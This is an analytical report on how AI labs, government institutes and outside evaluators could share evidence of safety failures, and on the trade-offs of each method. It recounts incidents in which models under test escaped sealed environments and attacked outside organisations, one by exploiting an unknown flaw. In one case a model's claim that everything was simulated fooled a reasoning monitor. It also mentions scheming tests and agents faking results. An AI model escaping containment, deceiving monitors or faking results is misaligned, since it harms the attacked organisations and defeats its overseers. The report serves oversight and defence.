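This version is the quickest to act on, which matters if agents are attacking someone at the time. It also leads most directly to copied repairs, and to shared artefacts if the sender attaches its monitoring software. The risk is that labs copying a monitor also copy its blind spots. Anthropic's tests showed that its new monitors for reviewing the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. They would have caught the other cases in the analysis, and a separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

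Some fixes are safe to send to everyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices that the company asked outside testers to adopt if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and confirm that each task has a solution. Labs can adopt these checks without depending on a shared component. Anthropic also requires live monitoring but lets testers choose between a model and fixed rules, which preserves some variety in monitoring methods.

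A shared tester can still spread such practices, and any gaps in them, from one lab to another. Irregular announced in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it is planning a white paper on running these tests securely, and OpenAI intends to contribute.

### Whether an outcome notice could have prevented the later cases

OpenAI noticed nothing until late May, so it could not have warned Anthropic in time to prevent the earliest of Anthropic's cases, which included a fourth incident, from January, that Anthropic eventually found. A warning in late May might have led Anthropic to start its search eight weeks sooner, discover the open connection at Irregular and get it closed for every lab. That could have prevented Meta's break-in, OpenAI's own case at Irregular and some of Anthropic's cases, but the dates in the companies' announcements are too imprecise to tell.

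The main obstacle to warning other labs about the earliest incidents was detecting them. Anthropic could have warned everyone in January if it had noticed its first case then, but it didn't notice until August. OpenAI could not have sent a useful warning in May because the news had not reached the right people inside the company.

OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July shows what an outcome notice can achieve. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed. It also gave details, including that the models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw. That detail did not apply to Anthropic, whose models had used a connection that was already open. The outcome itself did help Anthropic, which found three cases of its own within a day of starting its search. The announcement came too late to prevent those cases, but it exposed a fault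 that could have caused more.

The announcement did not prevent AISI's incident, which began four days later, on 25 July. By then, each developer knew that a model AISI was about to test had taken part in real attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved at Hugging Face, and Anthropic had identified the Mythos 5 case on 24 July. AISI mentions no private warning in its summary. A one-sentence message from Anthropic on 24 July could have arrived in time.

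AISI might have gone ahead even if it had received a direct message about Mythos 5. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. But a direct message would have been harder to dismiss than news about another company's sealed environment. Labs should send outcome notices to outside testers as well as to rivals, without waiting to finish their investigations.

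The dates suggest that an outcome notice can lead another organisation to look for a fault and stop using a dangerous set-up. One organisation did this within two days of OpenAI's announcement, but another began a risky test within four days. Two cases are too few to show how often such notices work.

### Why removing names does not hide one of six labs

Labs might send notices sooner if their rivals couldn't tell who had sent them, because disclosure can hurt the sender. The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Fortune that the break-ins had eroded trust in frontier models and would cause the labs problems with customers.

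NASA protects pilots by removing their names from reports, but this works only because there are so many pilots. Each yes-or-no detail that fits half the possible senders halves their number, so identifying one of N equally likely senders takes about log₂ N such details. That is about 15 for 40,000 pilots and 2.6 for six labs. Each lab that receives a report can also rule itself out, which leaves five possible senders, so two or three details are usually enough to identify the sender.

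Suppose an anonymous notice circulates among the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, reporting that an outside tester accidentally left an internet connection open. Among the cases made public, that description fits Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). If the notice adds that the lab's models broke into several organisations, only Anthropic fits. Neither detail names a company, and recipients would want to know both.

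Other people may also reveal the sender. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that AISI's incident had involved an OpenAI model and those of "another lab", which AISI identified as Anthropic the same day.

### What it costs to hide the sender

A lab could delay its notice until rivals can no longer connect it with a paused test or a postponed release, which might take months. Such a delay is fine for lessons about old failures, but it defeats the purpose of a warning. If OpenAI had waited even one month, Anthropic would probably have kept running tests in an environment with an open connection.

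Publishing incident reports in batches, for example every quarter, could help hide which lab sent each one. But a report would wait about six weeks on average, and the batch might still be too small to hide its sender. The evaluator METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If a year brought 44 reports, spread evenly over six labs, each quarterly batch would contain 11, or about two per lab. That could be enough to hide which lab reported a common failure, but might not hide which lab reported a serious break-in if it were the only one in the batch.

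The editor of a notice could avoid the wait by using coarse categories, leaving out any detail that fits fewer than three labs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases would then both be described as "a model under test attacked an outside system." Recipients could start a search with that description, but to choose a repair they would also need to know that one group of agents exploited a software flaw while the other used an open connection.

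Merging several labs' reports makes each contributor harder to identify, but it is possible only when the same thing has happened at more than one lab and somebody knows about both cases. Irregular knew of such cases by 29 July. It could have warned all its customers then, a day before Anthropic published, that models from more than one lab had reached outside systems from its environment. The notice would have hidden the labs' identities but not Irregular's.

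Merging also hides differences between labs. A merged report of AISI's incident might have said that models from two labs took 19 unsanctioned actions. Readers would not have known that one model took 17 of them, and might have focused more on the test environment than on that model.

Anonymity isn't worth delaying an urgent warning. The lab should put its name on the notice and rely on the sharing agreement to restrict how others use it. Batched or merged reports are better suited to common near misses, where a delay of a few weeks makes little difference.

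### Whether a notice without a repair is useless

Critics of thin notices can argue that an outcome notice warns other labs but withholds a fix that the sender may already have. Recipients may also be unable to judge whether the notice is accurate. The Record quoted a critic of Irregular's public statement as saying, "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

Each lab can stop the dangerous activity while it looks for its own fix, as Anthropic did on the first day of its search. By 31 August, Anthropic had built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test before they run. AISI was adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks could be solved as intended. OpenAI was isolating its agents more strictly and expanding its monitoring of their reasoning.

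These repairs differ in detail, but all three organisations chose tighter network controls and closer monitoring. They may have borrowed ideas, since they published their plans within four weeks of one another, or the problem may have few good solutions. Working separately seems to have produced some variety in the repairs, though less than one would expect from the reply.

A description of what the agents did can be useful even without a fix. Anthropic used published accounts of the incidents at OpenAI and AISI to build simulations. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that were open to cheating. In the simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI's published account had helped a rival study a possible cause of such incidents.

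The objection is strongest when a recipient cannot find the fault. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed the January case, which was among runs the company had not realised were connected. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of tests and from training. It flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

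An outcome notice should therefore include advice on where to look. "Search the tests you believe were sealed, too" would have helped Anthropic without giving it a repair to copy. The sender can add the type of control once investigators have confirmed it. Recipients can see the repair once they have filed their own plans, with the same exceptions as before.

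## Using a government institute or outside evaluator as go-between

An outcome notice goes straight from one lab to its rivals, so the sender has to trust them with everything in it. A go-between reduces the need for that trust because it passes on only part of what it learns. Government institutes and outside evaluators already test models from more than one lab, so they are well placed to notice when two labs' models have the same fault, though it is much less clear how often they tell anyone.

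### How a finding would travel

A complete exchange through a go-between would have six steps.

1. A lab and the go-between agree on what the go-between may examine and how it may use the findings.
2. The lab gives it access to a model, often before release, and sometimes to training records, monitoring systems and staff.
3. The go-between runs its own tests.
4. The lab receives its full results, corrects mistakes and marks what must stay confidential.
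5. The go-between compares results from several labs and writes a general lesson, leaving out names, test questions and repairs.
6. The other labs receive the lesson, and the go-between checks whether they have the same fault.

The exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came close to the first five steps. Each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each lab. The labs then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR published a single public report.

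The sixth step is the main advantage over a direct exchange. If an evaluator discovers that lab A's grader can see its model's reasoning, it can test for the same fault at lab B by taking a recorded training episode, changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, lab B learns about its own fault but nothing about lab A, and has to find its own repair. In the two-number model, p (the chance that a lab's method fails) goes down, while β (the share of failures common to all the labs) is unlikely to go up.

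A badly drafted confidentiality agreement could prevent an evaluator from using what it learns at one lab to test another. Such agreements usually restrict how the recipient uses information as well as whom it tells, so an evaluator that looked for a fault at lab B because it had seen one at lab A might breach its agreement with lab A. Labs should let evaluators use what they learn about failures to choose tests at other labs, but forbid them to describe the first lab's safeguards.

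### What the government institutes do

The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. By May 2026 it had agreements with five labs and had completed more than 40 assessments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models from several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) shows what a lab can gain. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Both institutes reported to OpenAI, and OpenAI decided what to tell the public.

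Institutes from several countries also belong to an international network. At its first meeting, in 2024, members agreed to share research, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", according to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025). The network has since run joint tests, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records who did what. In one exercise, Singapore led the tests of models in several languages. It ran all of these tests, wrote the guide for marking the answers and led the analysis. Japan translated the questions into ten languages and also ran its own tests, and the UK led a separate set of cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office joined the discussions and analysis but is not recorded as running tests in that exercise, though it ran cybersecurity tests in another.

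These exercises help institutes learn to test models in the same way. That makes results easier to compare, but it is not enough for one lab to learn what went wrong at another.

### What has passed from one lab to another

The public record does not show whether CAISI or AISI has ever passed a confidential finding about one lab's model to another lab. The US institute's 40 assessments could have led to dozens of such warnings or to none, and outsiders cannot tell which.

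As far as outsiders can see, rival labs have received evidence only through published reports. Every lab could learn from AISI's account of its July incident which models had acted without permission and roughly how. METR's risk report compared several companies. Publication gives all labs the same information, including those outside any agreement, but the author has to remove whatever could help an attacker, and a lab that most needs a warning may not realise that a general report applies to it.

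The institutes could publish more without exposing any lab. Each year they could report how many serious faults they had found, how many they had turned into lessons for other labs, and how often another lab then found the same fault. The last figure would be especially useful for judging whether the exchange was reducing failures and estimating how many faults the labs already had in common.

### Which findings institutes should pass on

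Thurnherr's paper is the most detailed guide to what the UK and US institutes should share, though it covers sharing with other institutes, not with labs. When information would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security. If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it. The more clearly the answer is yes, the stronger the case for withholding it or sharing it only with a trusted ally.

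The last column of the table below applies these categories to a separate problem, what would happen to the labs' methods if the labs received the information too.

| Information | Thurnherr's advice to institutes | Likely effect on labs' methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute; definitions of an incident | Share | Small, though a gap in a definition could hide the same events everywhere |
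| Standards for testing and managing risk; testing software | Share | Large, since every lab may prepare for the same tests |
| Test results, after the model's release | Case by case | Small, if the institute passes on only the outcome |
| Detailed test methods; preliminary research | Case by case | Large |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case | Small |
| Test results before release; early access to models | Withhold | Small for outcomes, but they reveal a lab's commercial plans |
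| Detailed reports of cyber incidents at labs | Withhold | Small, if the institute removes the repair |
| Model weights, private datasets and training secrets | Withhold | Very large |

The two columns differ most on standards and testing software. Thurnherr recommends sharing these by default because they contain few secrets, build capacity at newer institutes and spare companies from conflicting demands in different countries. But sharing them would also do the most to make labs alike. Test results are more sensitive for the company tested, but much less likely than standards or software to change how its rivals train their models.

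Thurnherr's paper warns that too much sharing could create a research "monoculture" and that institutes may find it hard to abandon a strategy once others have adopted it, but it leaves both risks out of its framework. An institute could add a third question, whether recipients would copy the information into their own safeguards or tests. Institutes could then agree on which risks to measure and how to report uncertainty, while each wrote its own test questions. Companies would have to prepare for more tests, and some of the extra work would be wasteful, but one institute might catch a fault that another missed.

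Thurnherr would withhold pre-release results because labs could lose trust in the institute and, while testing remains voluntary, refuse it access. This rule needs an exception when a test exposes a fault that released models probably share, because waiting for the new model's release leaves people at risk. The institute could test the released models for the fault without saying where it first appeared.

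### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab. Outsiders who only query a finished model cannot see how the lab trained it or whether anyone read the monitor's alerts. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the intended role as watching models during training, talking to staff, and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

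Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun such work. Its six members have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers:

- evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow topic and need the company's approval to publish;
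- those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute;
- those in the third, so far only METR, add employee-like access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors. The table sets their work beside METR's at Anthropic.

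| Assessor | What it examines | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Anthropic, and the public after narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, and the public after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI, and the public through two reports, after redactions |
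| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in full; the public after redactions, and only about released models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but the agreements fall well short of that, as Transluce states directly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce may see more. Apollo's team of six has four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney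 Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that nobody has set standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

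The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants labs to learn from each other. An assessor who examined only the finished model, or only the quality of its tests, could easily miss training code that breaks the lab's own policy, as Anthropic's training code did.

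The ban on publishing Transluce's findings about internal-only models also limits what rivals learn. This matters because agents running unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, and labs may keep their most capable systems internal for longer. A board committee will see Transluce's full report and can order a fix at OpenAI, but it has no evident reason to tell Google. The agreement could let Transluce send other labs a one-sentence description of any serious failure, even when the model must stay secret.

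### METR inside two rival labs

METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could leak information between them. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* mentions companies' fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from METR's team for this reason, though it may share details when a question of risk justifies it.

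METR restricts its staff's access to one another's projects. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on something else cannot see the embedded team's work. METR (2026) says in a February description of its confidentiality rules that only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's output. Everyone else at METR knows the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation has its own secret copy of the analysis code. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

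A go-between that holds several labs' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models through METR's account, and others later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. A go-between can limit how much a single break-in could expose by storing confidential material only on the labs' own premises, as METR did when it reviewed OpenAI's monitoring over the summer.

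These measures protect documents and model outputs better than ideas. An evaluator who has seen an effective monitor at one lab is unlikely to forget it when judging another's, and may recommend something similar without naming the source. There is no public evidence that METR has carried a technique from one lab to the other. To make this less likely, METR could report only failures and leave repairs to the lab, except for repairs that meet the conditions for sending to everyone. It could also record any advice it gives, so that an auditor could check whether both labs received the same recommendation.

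The walls can also hide faults that the labs share. If the team at Anthropic and the team at OpenAI each find the same fault and never talk, no one at METR will know that the labs share it. Shared faults matter most for β. To identify them, each team could write a short outcome notice that doesn't describe the lab's safeguards. Two or three METR staff who work at neither lab could then compare the notices and ask the teams to run a particular test when they see a match. Both labs would have to consent. The comparison would work better with more than two labs, because with only two, each would know that an unexplained new test came from the other's results.

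### What others lose when evidence stays inside

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, it had seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

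A rival that relied on the public report might therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably and copied it. METR's warning reduces that risk without revealing the examples. But the warning does not describe what the monitoring missed, so other labs cannot test their own monitors for the same weakness. Anthropic could have let METR name the general kind of behaviour, so that rivals had something to look for.

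In some cases a lab has a better reason to withhold evidence. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. His concern is reasonable because the causes of the speed-up are closer to method than to safety evidence, and rivals who adopted them would build more capable models, perhaps without making them safer.

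Because the lab chooses what to redact, an independent reviewer has to judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed the redactions on criteria including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. Readers can then learn whether a lab is withholding trade secrets or unfavorable findings.

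Evaluators have gained more freedom to report their findings publicly over the year, at least under the written terms of their agreements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. After METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, they gave the company a 61-page report, but the public received only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the October agreement with Anthropic, METR can publish its findings without approval and object to redactions. Apollo and Transluce can also say publicly how the limits on their work affected their conclusions. Apollo still cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

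At a minimum, an evaluator should be free to say whether the hidden evidence makes the risk look higher or lower than the public evidence does. This reveals almost nothing about a lab's method, and it can keep rivals from drawing the wrong conclusion.

### Double-blind tests

A lab also has reason to fear what an evaluator could learn from a model's weights, and an evaluator has reason to fear that the lab will train on its test questions. A double-blind evaluation hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the lab. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described Google DeepMind's first such test with a proprietary model in August.

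The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, with unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own questions. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. Anthropic and the UK institute had rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so neither side risked revealing anything confidential.

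The tests ran in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. An evaluation in an enclave generally works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
2. Each side submits the code it wants to run. The two sides approve the programs and agree on which results may leave the enclave.
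3. The enclave starts and loads the approved code. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that code, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it.
4. Each side checks the signed fingerprint against the code it approved. This check, called attestation, is the proof of what is running. If the fingerprints match, each side releases its decryption key to the enclave and to nothing else.
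5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the scoring code marks the answers.
6. The agreed results come out, while the weights and questions stay sealed.

In the pilot, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. In other tests, the agreement would determine which results are released. Releasing a single score reveals the least, but an evaluator who can also read the answers can check whether the scoring code marked them incorrectly.

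Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code was a good test. It also does not show by itself that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A lab could address this by letting an auditor compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one from its live service. In the pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so a sceptical evaluator might prefer to run the test on another company's machines.

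Double-blind testing is a fairly good way to stop labs that take the same hidden test from training on its questions, but they can still learn from their scores. Suppose a lab submits 20 versions of a model to a 400-question test, and each version's true pass rate on such questions is 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 93% by luck. The lab may then release that version and report the higher score, although it is no safer than the others. The evaluator should limit the number of attempts and use fresh questions for the final one.

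Many of the most important tests do not fit in a sealed box:

- **Agents with outside access.** An agent that needs the internet or another company's software has to send information out, which breaks the seal. The evaluator can build imitation websites inside the enclave, but a model may notice that they are fake.
- **Attacks that a person adapts.** A skilled tester reads each answer before choosing the next attack. This is possible only if answers can leave the enclave and new questions can enter without the developer's approval each time.
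- **Research on the model's internals.** The developer would have to approve code that analyses the weights and releases only a summary, and an unexpected finding would be hard to follow up.
- **The lab's whole safety system.** Monitors, account checks and human reviewers mostly work outside the model.
- **Training records and company practice.** A model's answers reveal little about how the lab trained it or whether staff follow company policy.

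Double-blind tests are best for comparing how several labs' models answer the same dangerous requests. Finding out why a safeguard failed usually requires an evaluator inside the lab.

### Whether one examiner gives every lab the same blind spot

If one body examines every lab, every lab inherits its oversights. Labs will also prepare for its tests, even without seeing the questions, because they soon learn what kind of behaviour it looks for. Apollo Research shows how this could happen. In 2024 it tested six frontier models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal against the developer's wishes. Its *Scheming research* also lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6, and it has helped OpenAI stress-test training meant to prevent scheming. Apollo's expertise is a good reason to hire it, but if its idea of scheming leaves something out, several labs could train and test their models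 with the same omission.

The size of the problem depends on how often examiners miss faults. Suppose three labs have the same hidden fault, and an examiner misses such a fault 30% of the time. If one examiner uses the same test at all three labs, there is about a 30% chance that nobody finds it. If each lab has a different examiner, and the examiners miss faults independently, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

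Real examiners probably don't miss faults independently, for the same reason that the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes. If each examiner misses 10% of easy faults and 50% of hard ones, and half of all faults are hard, each still misses 30% on average. But all three miss the same fault 6.3% of the time, which is more than twice the 2.7% expected if their oversights were independent, though still far below the 30% that a single examiner misses.

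Using several examiners helps only if a discovery at one lab leads to a check at the others, which is why the sixth step of the exchange matters so much. If the examiners keep their discoveries to themselves, each lab still has a 30% chance of an undetected fault, the same as with a single examiner.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised to work with several outsiders to build an assessment system with "diverse expertise and approaches". But its four assessors look mostly at different things, so on most questions OpenAI will have only one outside opinion. Similarly, several national institutes provide little more than one opinion if they all use one institute's questions and marking guide. In the network's joint tests, Australia added its own measures and checked the marking, which probably did more for independence than repeating the same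 test would have.

A single examiner can compare labs on the same scale and is most likely to recognise a fault it has seen before. It also costs less, which helps while few people can do this work, though more money is becoming available. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

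The best compromise is to have one examiner visit every lab and, for the most dangerous risks, to give each lab a second examiner that works for no other lab. The second should choose its own tests before reading the first one's results. Comparing their results also gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. If the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15 and 10 of these are the same, the total is roughly 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together they have found 25 different faults, so about five remain. This assumes that the two work independently. If they tend to notice the same faults, more than five remain.

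Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, and Reuters notes that experts see this as a threat to independence. A lab that chooses both of its examiners may also pick two with similar views. Ties between labs and examiners can be close. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What the US government may require

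The White House has been preparing a common framework for testing frontier models since an executive order in June. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had sent a draft to the labs for comment by late July, but that no draft was public by the end of that month. The labs can therefore begin adjusting to the same tests, while outside researchers cannot check what the tests leave out. The government could instead publish the risks the tests cover and the rules for reporting results, but keep the test questions from everyone, including the labs.

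The White House accord's deadline for hiring an external auditor is 31 December 2026. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, so it may not need to do much more.

Several bills would turn such promises into duties. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require developers of frontier models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that an under secretary of commerce could license those organisations, and that the commerce secretary could restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Mark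 Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's legislation, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months and give it full access to records, staff and systems. That access would answer a complaint in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that evaluators depend on data, logs and models that the companies control. Companies that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

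All of this is far from certain. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill would also override state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which makes it more controversial. Democrats will control Congress from January, and some Republicans may support new rules. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that such rules will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry.

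Licensing several auditors will not be enough to keep their judgements independent. If labs hire their own, the auditor with the easiest or most familiar test may end up with most of the work. The licensing official could instead assign each lab a pair of auditors, with no two labs getting the same pair. Any law Congress passes should also let auditors use a failure they find at one company to choose tests at another, because their contracts with the companies may otherwise forbid it.

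## Recording safety techniques that failed

A registry of failed safety techniques has more trouble than any other design in keeping evidence separate from method. A negative result, meaning a finding that a technique did not work or made things worse, is useful to a rival lab only if it names the technique. For example, a rival can use the finding that training a model to confess its mistakes did not make it more honest, but not a report that an unnamed honesty technique failed. By contrast, an evaluator can warn a lab about a fault without describing the safeguard in which it first appeared.

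Naming a failed technique shows rivals which line of research the lab is following, and they may copy the technique if a small change could make it work for them. The greater danger to the variety of methods, though, is that other labs will abandon a sound technique because it failed once.

### The nearest things to a registry

No registry of failed AI safety techniques appears to exist, and nobody seems to have published a detailed design for one that labs would share. The closest proposal is a short post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. It sketches a journal that would accept negative results, linked to a system in which researchers submit their plans in advance and are guaranteed publication whatever they find.

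The post concludes that a database of failed techniques "doesn't seem like a very good idea", mainly because it would be costly and unlikely to succeed. A failure is hardly evidence if the people who tried the technique weren't competent, so skilled reviewers would have to check each entry, and they have better uses for their time. The database would also lack private work, and its visible gaps might lead novices to dangerous research that others had deliberately left out. The post suggests cheaper substitutes, such as small grants for writing up failures.

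Researchers have long wanted such a record. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* said the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* includes ideas that did not work in its list of about 800 links, but it was compiled from papers and posts, so it could cover only what somebody had chosen to publish. A few researchers publish their failures unprompted, as boristhebrave (2025) did after a sabbatical in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*. Machine-learning conferences also host workshops for negative results, such as I Can't Believe It's Not Better, but none of these sources can show which experiments remain unpublished.

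### What DeepMind published about sparse autoencoders

The most useful example for an entry to follow is a 2025 study by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a frontier lab. They tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a technique they had put a lot of work into, helped with the practical task of recognising harmful requests. An SAE is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept people can understand, so that they could look inside a model for something like an intention to deceive.

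They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. Both had about 4,000 training examples. The harder test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from training. The probes were nearly perfect even on these. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the new examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

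Smith and colleagues wrote that the model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that the SAE might have failed to find it. They added that no single negative result was a strong reason to change one's mind, and that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones. Their team moved most of its effort elsewhere because several other projects had also been disappointing. They still expected SAEs to be useful for some jobs, such as finding misleading patterns in a dataset.

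SAEs were already public, so Google gave away no secret by naming them. A lab whose own unpublished technique had failed would give away more by reporting the failure.

A registry could also easily overcount failures like this one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so counting the two studies as separate trials would exaggerate how independent the evidence of failure is.

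### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when failures go unrecorded. Turner and colleagues measured this for antidepressants in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). Companies seeking US approval for a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials in advance and submit the results. Turner's team took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals.

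| FDA's judgement of the trial | Number | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but by the FDA's assessment 51% had. The drugs' average effect also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner's team could measure these differences only because the FDA held a list of the trials, which the companies could not edit.

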